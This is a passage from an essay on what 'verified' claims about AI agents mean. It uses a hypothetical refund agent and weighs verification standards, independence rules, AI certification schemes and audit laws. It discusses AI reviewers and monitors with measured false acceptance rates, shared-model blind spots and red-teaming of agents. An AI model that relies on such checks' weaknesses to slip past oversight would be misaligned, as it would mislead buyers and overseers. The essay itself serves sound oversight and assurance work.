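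If hundreds of customers each accepted a product because the others had, and none examined an audit closely, their acceptance doesn't amount to hundreds of independent judgments. It is no better as evidence than agreement among AI reviewers that make the same errors.

DeepDelver admits that the customer company knowingly adopted inaccurate policies, because nobody had time to rewrite them, so the customer was not simply deceived. A label can be attractive because it lets a buyer stop checking. Teknis's position seems different, since it relied on a mathematical claim by a government laboratory and would have needed rare expertise to test it.

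Neither case measures how much a label reduces checking, because nobody compared these customers with similar ones who had seen no label. The size of this effect matters a great deal, as the refund shop shows. Suppose an employee reviews every refund before the money moves. Let *h* be the share of wrong refunds that the employee catches when there is no label, and *k* the share caught among refunds marked "verified". If the checker's false acceptance rate is *f* and the shop blocks whatever the checker rejects, adding the checker reduces the number of wrong refunds only if

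**f(1 − k) < 1 − h**

The left side is the share of wrong refunds that get past both the checker and an employee who has seen the label, and the right side is the share that get past the employee alone.

Take the agent that makes 200 wrong decisions in every 1,000, and an employee who catches 60% of them unaided. Without a checker, 80 wrong refunds go out. With one, the number depends on how much the employee relaxes:

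| Checker's false acceptance rate | Employee still catches 60% | Employee catches 30% | Employee stops checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 56 | 98 | 140 |
| 0.30 | 24 | 42 | 60 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 7 | 10 |

With the weak checker in the top row, the shop is worse off than before if the label makes the employee half as vigilant. It breaks even when the employee catches about 43% of the labeled errors. With the other two checkers, the shop sends out fewer wrong refunds even if the employee stops looking.

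The table probably makes the checker look better than it is. It rests on the assumption that a person can spot the errors the checker misses as easily as the ones it stops, but the person and the checker are likely to struggle with the same ambiguous conversations. It also leaves out the correct refunds that the checker blocks.

A vendor or a large customer could measure *k* directly by giving employees a set of refunds that includes known mistakes, showing the "verified" mark to a randomly chosen half, and counting the mistakes each group catches. The employees should not know the experiment is about the label, since people who know they are being watched for carelessness will check more than usual. The same experiment could compare "verified" with a more exact phrase, such as "a second model found no problem". If the exact phrase leaves employees more alert, a shop with a weak checker could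 prevent some wrong refunds by changing only the wording.

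## Standards for claims of verification and what a label should state

Rules for more exact wording already exist. Most are voluntary, and they were written for software projects, security products and greenhouse gas reports, not AI agents. They still cover most of what a buyer of a "verified" agent would want to know.

### Verification as confirming a claim

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a vocabulary for inspectors, laboratories and auditors called *Conformity assessment* (2020), or ISO/IEC 17000. It defines verification as "confirmation of truthfulness" through objective evidence that stated requirements have been met.

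ISO also classifies checks by who performs them. A first-party check is done by the organization that provides the product, a second-party check by someone with a user's interest in the product, such as the buyer, and a third-party check by someone independent of the provider who has no such interest. For the refund agent, these would be the vendor, the shop and an outside auditor. All three kinds of check can count as verification, so a vendor that checks its own agent may use the word. If the vendor hires a consultant but controls the work, the check is still first-party.

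The Accountability Framework's *Verification* (2022), written for supply chains, defines verification more narrowly, as checking by people who are not involved in the operation under assessment.

A companion standard, ISO/IEC 17029, sets rules for organizations that verify claims. *Conformity assessment* (2022), a draft from the Bahamas Bureau of Standards and Quality, reproduces it in full. The text lists artificial intelligence among the standard's possible new applications.

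ISO/IEC 17029 distinguishes verification from validation differently than engineers do. Verification confirms that a claim about the past is true, while validation confirms that a claim about the future is plausible. Someone can verify the claim "Yesterday's 412 refunds all went to the original payment method." The claim "This agent sends refunds to the original payment method" also covers tomorrow's refunds, so it would need validation in ISO's sense, or certification, which attests that something conforms for a defined period. By this standard, "verified" is the wrong word for an agent's badge on a sales page, even if the vendor has checked every past refund.

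The standard also separates verification from testing. A test measures a characteristic of a product, and a verifier can use the result as evidence for or against a claim.

Several of its rules protect the verifier's judgment. The people who gather the evidence can't decide whether to confirm the claim, and an organization can't verify a claim it helped a client prepare. The written result, called a verification statement, must identify the claim and the period it covers, the requirements, the scope, the date, and whether the verifier is a first, second or third party. A client may use a mark only for the claim that the verifier confirmed, and readers must be able to trace the mark to the statement.

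These rules bind only organizations that adopt them or whose customers or regulators require them, so other vendors can print "verified" on their websites without following ISO/IEC 17029.

### Three kinds of independence

"Independent" needs as much care as "verified". IEEE (2005), an engineering association, divides independence into three parts in the 2004 edition of its verification standard, IEEE 1012:

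- Technical independence means that the checkers did not develop the software and form their own understanding of the problem.
- Managerial independence means that a separate organization decides what to examine and how, and can report its findings without the developers' approval.
- Financial independence means that the developers don't control the checkers' budget.

The standard describes five common arrangements:

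| Arrangement | Who checks | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organization | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | An organization chosen by the main contractor, which it reports to | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organization working alongside the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably not those who built the software | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
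| Embedded | The developer's own staff, focused on whether the team follows its procedures | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

The looser arrangements have advantages, since internal checkers know the system and integrated ones can report faults while the developers are still working. But internal checkers may share the assumptions that led the developers to miss an error, and a manager can divert their budget when the project runs late.

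The appropriate arrangement depends on the stakes. An example scheme in the same edition assigns software to one of four levels, based on the severity of an error and the likelihood of the conditions that cause it. Losing some money counts as "marginal", the second-lowest category of harm. But if the conditions that cause the loss arise often, the software belongs at level 3 of 4, where the modified arrangement is appropriate under the standard. A refund agent that gets one decision in five wrong would probably belong there. If its errors were very rare, it would drop to level 1.

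The new edition (IEEE, 2025) covers hardware and whole systems as well as software. The older text remains useful here because a vendor following it must explain which kind of independence they mean.

### Grades of assurance in the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, grades assurance on seven levels. Each evaluation assurance level (EAL) includes more evidence than the one below:

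| Level | Name | Main addition |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Independent tests against a specification, possible without the developer's help |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | Design information and test results from the developer |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | More complete tests and controls on how the product is developed |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | More detail about the design and its implementation |
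| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | Design descriptions in a restricted notation with defined meanings |
| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | A mathematical model of selected security policies |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | A formal specification and a formal high-level design |

In the Common Criteria, only the top two assurance levels, EAL6 and EAL7, have "verified" in their official names. The heading for EAL5 also includes the word, but its official name does not, so usage is inconsistent even in a standard devoted to assurance.

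At EAL7, the phrase "formally verified" applies to the design. Evaluators need formal descriptions of the security policy, the functions and the high-level design, and evidence that these correspond. They also independently confirm all of the developer's test results. EAL7 requires a mapping from the code to the design, but not a machine-checked proof that the code meets its specification. The Lean proofs about lean-zip's code go further in that respect, though nobody evaluated lean-zip's development process or its resistance to attack as EAL7 requires.

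The level measures how thoroughly evaluators examined a product, not how much the product is supposed to do. A document called the security target lists the security functions under evaluation. A product with only one modest function on that list could still earn a high level, so a buyer who compares two products by level alone might choose the one that does less.

The standard has a useful rule that a developer can add requirements to a level if it justifies them, but cannot claim a level "minus" a requirement it failed to meet.

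The levels also reflect the cost of evaluation. EAL1 is inexpensive, and EAL4 is the highest level developers can probably afford for an existing product line. EAL7 is practical only for products with a narrow security function. The shop's payment program might qualify for EAL7, but a language model would be hard to evaluate even at EAL4, which requires a description of the product's modular design.

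### Laws and standards for AI

The European Union's AI Act requires a conformity assessment for "high-risk" systems. For most of the high-risk uses it lists, such as screening job applicants, the provider assesses its own system. For remote biometric identification and some related uses, an outside organization, called a notified body, must do the assessment unless the provider has applied recognized standards in full. When AI is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, that product's rules apply, and they often require an outside assessment.

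A product carries the same CE mark whether its manufacturer assessed it alone or a notified body took part. If a notified body took part, its identification number follows the mark, but few consumers know that this number distinguishes outside assessment from self-assessment.

The Act, as adopted in 2024, applied these duties to the listed uses from August 2026 and to regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. An ordinary refund agent is not on the high-risk list, so neither route would apply to it, whatever the dates.

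In the United States, NIST followed its request for information on agent security with an AI Agent Standards Initiative, announced in February 2026. Neither contains requirements that a product can meet, so a vendor that advertises alignment with NIST's work on agents should name a finished document and the part of it that the product follows.

AIUC-1 is already on the market. The company behind it, AIUC, wrote it specifically for AI agents and accredits the firms that audit them. Sensiba, one of these firms, describes a review of production code, configuration and logs, followed by thousands of adversarial prompts before a certificate is issued. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* also describes combining adversarial testing with a structured audit. Certified companies can display a trustmark in a public registry run by the Cloud Security Alliance. The Alliance says certification involves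 quarterly red-teaming, meaning repeated attempts to make the agent misbehave.

This is much more than a model rereading its own answer, and quarterly tests suit products that change often. But all three descriptions come from organizations that sell or promote the certification, and the vendor chooses its auditor and decides which agent to certify. A buyer also can't learn much from "thousands of adversarial prompts" without knowing how many succeeded and how varied they were. Buyers should ask for the report behind the trustmark and check that it covers the agent being sold.

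*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter system for the companies that build the most advanced models. It defines an audit as a third party using access to nonpublic information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its practices. The paper describes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Auditors rely less on what the company tells them as the levels rise, and at AAL-4 they could rule out significant deception.

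Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They say AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible. These grades directly reflect how much an auditor has to trust the audited company, unlike the Common Criteria levels. Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when those conditions change. This matters for agents because a new model version can invalidate an audit within days.

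The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, requires annual outside audits from January 1, 2028. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using over 10²⁶ operations. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that similar laws in California and New York do not require such audits.

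The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own published safety framework. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. DLA Piper (2026) points out that the law gives no state body an explicit right to see an unredacted copy, although the developer has to keep one.

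Cooley (2026), another law firm, describes the law as a move from transparency to verification. That is fair in the ISO sense of verification, since an outsider will check a claim against stated requirements. But the developer writes much of those requirements itself, so an auditor could confirm that the developer followed a weak framework.

The Illinois law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A vendor that falsely calls a refund agent "verified" would instead risk violating consumer law.

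| Standard or law | Does it govern the word "verified"? | Who checks | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17000 and 17029 | Yes, for organizations that adopt them | First, second or third party | Information about the process; the status of a statement on request |
| IEEE 1012 | Defines verification and its forms of independence for projects that adopt it | Ranges from the developer's staff to a separate organization | No general requirement to publish results |
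| Common Criteria | Only in the names of certain levels | Evaluators, using evidence from the developer | Usually the certificate and security target |
| EU AI Act | No; its term is "conformity assessment" | The provider or a notified body | The CE mark and, for many systems, a public database entry |
| NIST's agent initiative | No | Nobody yet | Requests for comment and project documents |
| AIUC-1 | No; its terms are "certified" and "trustmark" | AIUC and an auditor it has accredited | A listing with the trustmark |
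| Proposed AALs | Defines audits as third-party verification, but has no legal force | Independent auditors | A summary or redacted report, if adopted |
| Illinois law | No; its term is "audit" | An outside auditor | A summary and a redacted report |

None of these standards would stop a vendor of refund agents from labeling its product "verified" unless the vendor had chosen to follow the standard or had promised a customer that it would.

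### Whether a second AI model can be independent

Suppose the vendor's agent runs on one company's model and another company's model reviews each refund. The vendor chooses the reviewer, pays for it and writes its instructions, then advertises "independent verification".

The vendor has a reasonable case. The reviewer did not make the decision and can study the records in a fresh context, which gives it some of the technical independence that IEEE describes. It also has no career or colleagues to influence its judgment. Paying for the review doesn't by itself rule out independence, since companies pay their financial auditors and Illinois allows developers to pay theirs. The vendor can also test a model on thousands of cases with known answers, which is rarely possible with a human auditor, and a reviewer with a measured false acceptance rate may deserve more confidence than a consultant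 with an impressive title.

ISO defines independence as the freedom of a person or organization from the control of another. The reviewing model is neither a person nor an organization, and the vendor controls its instructions, what evidence it sees, and how certain it must be before rejecting a refund. If it rejects too many, the vendor can rewrite the prompt or switch models. ISO treats even an outside company under this kind of control as part of a first-party check. ISO/IEC 17029 also requires the verifier to be a legal entity, or part of one, that can be held responsible for its work. A model can't be held responsible, and the company that supplies it has not agreed to accept responsibility for each refund.

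The reviewer also lacks managerial and financial independence, the other two kinds IEEE defines. It doesn't choose which refunds to examine, and the vendor could save money by having it check only one in ten. Its technical independence is uncertain because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

I find the second argument stronger. Under these standards, the second model is best understood as a tool the vendor uses in a first-party check. This is legitimate verification, but the vendor shouldn't call it third-party, and "independent" needs an explanation. The vendor could tell the buyer, "A different company's model reviewed this refund under our instructions."

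Under IEEE's rules, when developers and independent checkers share a tool, the checkers are supposed to test it for errors that could hide faults in the software. This suggests that a vendor whose agent and reviewer share a base model should also test that model for errors that could hide the agent's faults.

A check can also be organizationally independent without being technically independent, or the reverse. If an outside auditor uses the same model as the agent, the check is still third-party as long as the auditor chooses the cases, writes the instructions, obtains the records directly and takes responsibility for the verdict. However, the model might repeat the agent's errors. A vendor that checks its own agent with another company's model may reduce that risk, but the check is not third-party. A label must therefore state who controlled the check and which model performed it.

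Instead of hiring an auditor, the shop could choose the reviewer and write the reviewer's instructions itself. This would cost less and make the review a second-party check. The shop loses money when a bad refund gets through, so it has less reason than the vendor to make the reviewer lenient.

### What a label should state

The following list draws on the standards above and the experiments on the four kinds of check. No standard contains all of it, though ISO/IEC 17029 requires much of it. That standard's own list for verification statements doesn't include the checker's error rates.

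1. The exact claim, and whether it concerns one refund, a set of past refunds or a version of the software.
2. The specification, with a way to read it.
3. The kind of check: proof, test execution, review by a different model, or self-critique.
4. The checker's relation to the producer, including whether they use the same model and who controls the check.
5. What the check covered and what it left out, including anything a proof assumes.
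6. The measured false acceptance and false rejection rates, and the data behind them. If nobody has measured them, the label should say so.
7. The version and date, and which changes end the label's validity.
8. Who ran the check and takes responsibility for the result.

A gate that enforces a fixed rule needs the same information, and its label should state that a program checked the refund against that rule.

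### Four labels for the refund agent

The products and figures in these examples are invented. Each label leaves out the word "verified" and names the check directly.

For formal verification of the payment program:

> **We have proved that no order can receive two refund instructions from our payment program.** The proof covers every sequence of requests to version 2.3. The formal rule and proof can be downloaded. We wrote both and checked the proof with two separately developed proof checkers on December 1, 2026. The proof assumes that the checkers, compiler, runtime and order records are correct. It doesn't cover refunds sent another way, where the money goes or whether the customer consented. We give no error rates because the proof covers every case within these limits. We have not measured how often the assumptions fail. This label no longer applies if the program changes. Northgate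 Software is responsible for the result.

For test execution:

> **We tested the agent in 300 simulated conversations, and it broke none of our three refund rules.** The rules are published with this label. We drew 300 different situations at random from last year's refund requests and checked a dummy bank's records after each conversation. For similar conversations, the failure rate is probably below 1%. We did not test deliberate attacks or languages other than English. Our tests wrongly passed 2 of 30 versions of the agent with known faults (7%) and wrongly failed 1 of 20 correct versions (5%). The agent could not see the tests. Northgate Software wrote and ran them on December 1, 2026, and is responsible for the result. The result applies to agent version 5.1 and expires with any change to its model, instructions or tools.

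For independent model review:

> **A different company's model reviewed the refund for order 1234 and found no broken rule.** The reviewer read the conversation, the order record and our published refund policy on December 4, 2026. It did not check whether the money arrived. We chose the reviewer and wrote its instructions. On 500 of this agent's past decisions that two employees judged, it approved 18 of 100 wrong ones (18%) and rejected 20 of 400 right ones (5%). We have not measured how it performs against attacks. The label applies to this refund only, with agent version 5.1 and reviewer version 3. Northgate Software ran the review and is responsible for the result.

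For same-model self-critique:

> **Self-checked: the agent's own model found no problem with the refund for order 1234.** The model reread the conversation and our published refund policy in a new session on December 4, 2026. It did not look up the payment, and no other model, program or person checked this refund. On the same 500 past decisions, self-checking approved 60 of the 100 wrong ones (60%) and rejected 40 of the 400 right ones (10%). We have not measured how it performs against attacks. This label applies only to this refund and agent version 5.1. Northgate Software ran the check and is responsible for the result.

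A buyer can use the last two labels to compare the checks. If the agent is right 80% of the time, about 95% of the refunds the different model approves are right, compared with about 86% of those that pass self-checking.

### Objections to detailed labels

The most practical objection is the amount of labor required. The vendor in these examples needed employees to judge 500 decisions to find 100 wrong ones. Even then, the measured false acceptance rate was 18%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 27%. If the agent improves until it is right 99% of the time, finding 100 mistakes would take about 10,000 decisions. Judging those at two minutes each would take more than 300 hours, and the vendor may have to start again with a new model version.

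A small vendor can't do this every month. It could use planted errors instead, provided it discloses this on the label. It could also publish older figures and name the version they came from, or write "not measured". Writing "not measured" costs nothing, and a buyer who sees it knows to rely on the check less.

Secrecy is a better reason for leaving out some details. If a label revealed that the reviewer often mistakes sarcasm for consent, a fraudster could exploit it. A vendor may also want to keep its prompts from competitors. But it can publish an error rate without publishing the wordings that cause errors. For the details it withholds, it could sensibly follow the Illinois law, which generally requires a developer that redacts a document to describe what kind of information it removed and why. Brundage and colleagues would likewise allow a shortened public report while the company's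 board, and sometimes regulators, received the full one. A buyer with a large contract could ask for similar access under a confidentiality agreement.

An employee approving refunds won't read all eight items each time, so the first sentence of each sample label has to be accurate on its own. The shop's screen could show only "A different model found no broken rule" and link to the rest. The purchasing manager, an insurer or a journalist may read the full label and can catch a misleading claim on behalf of people who never open it.

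A vendor that labels its product honestly may lose business to one that doesn't. A shop comparing "our reviewer misses 18% of wrong refunds" with "verified by AI" may pick the second product, even if its checker misses 70%. A buyer can prevent this by asking every bidder for the same eight items before looking at prices, and by treating a missing error rate as unknown instead of zero.
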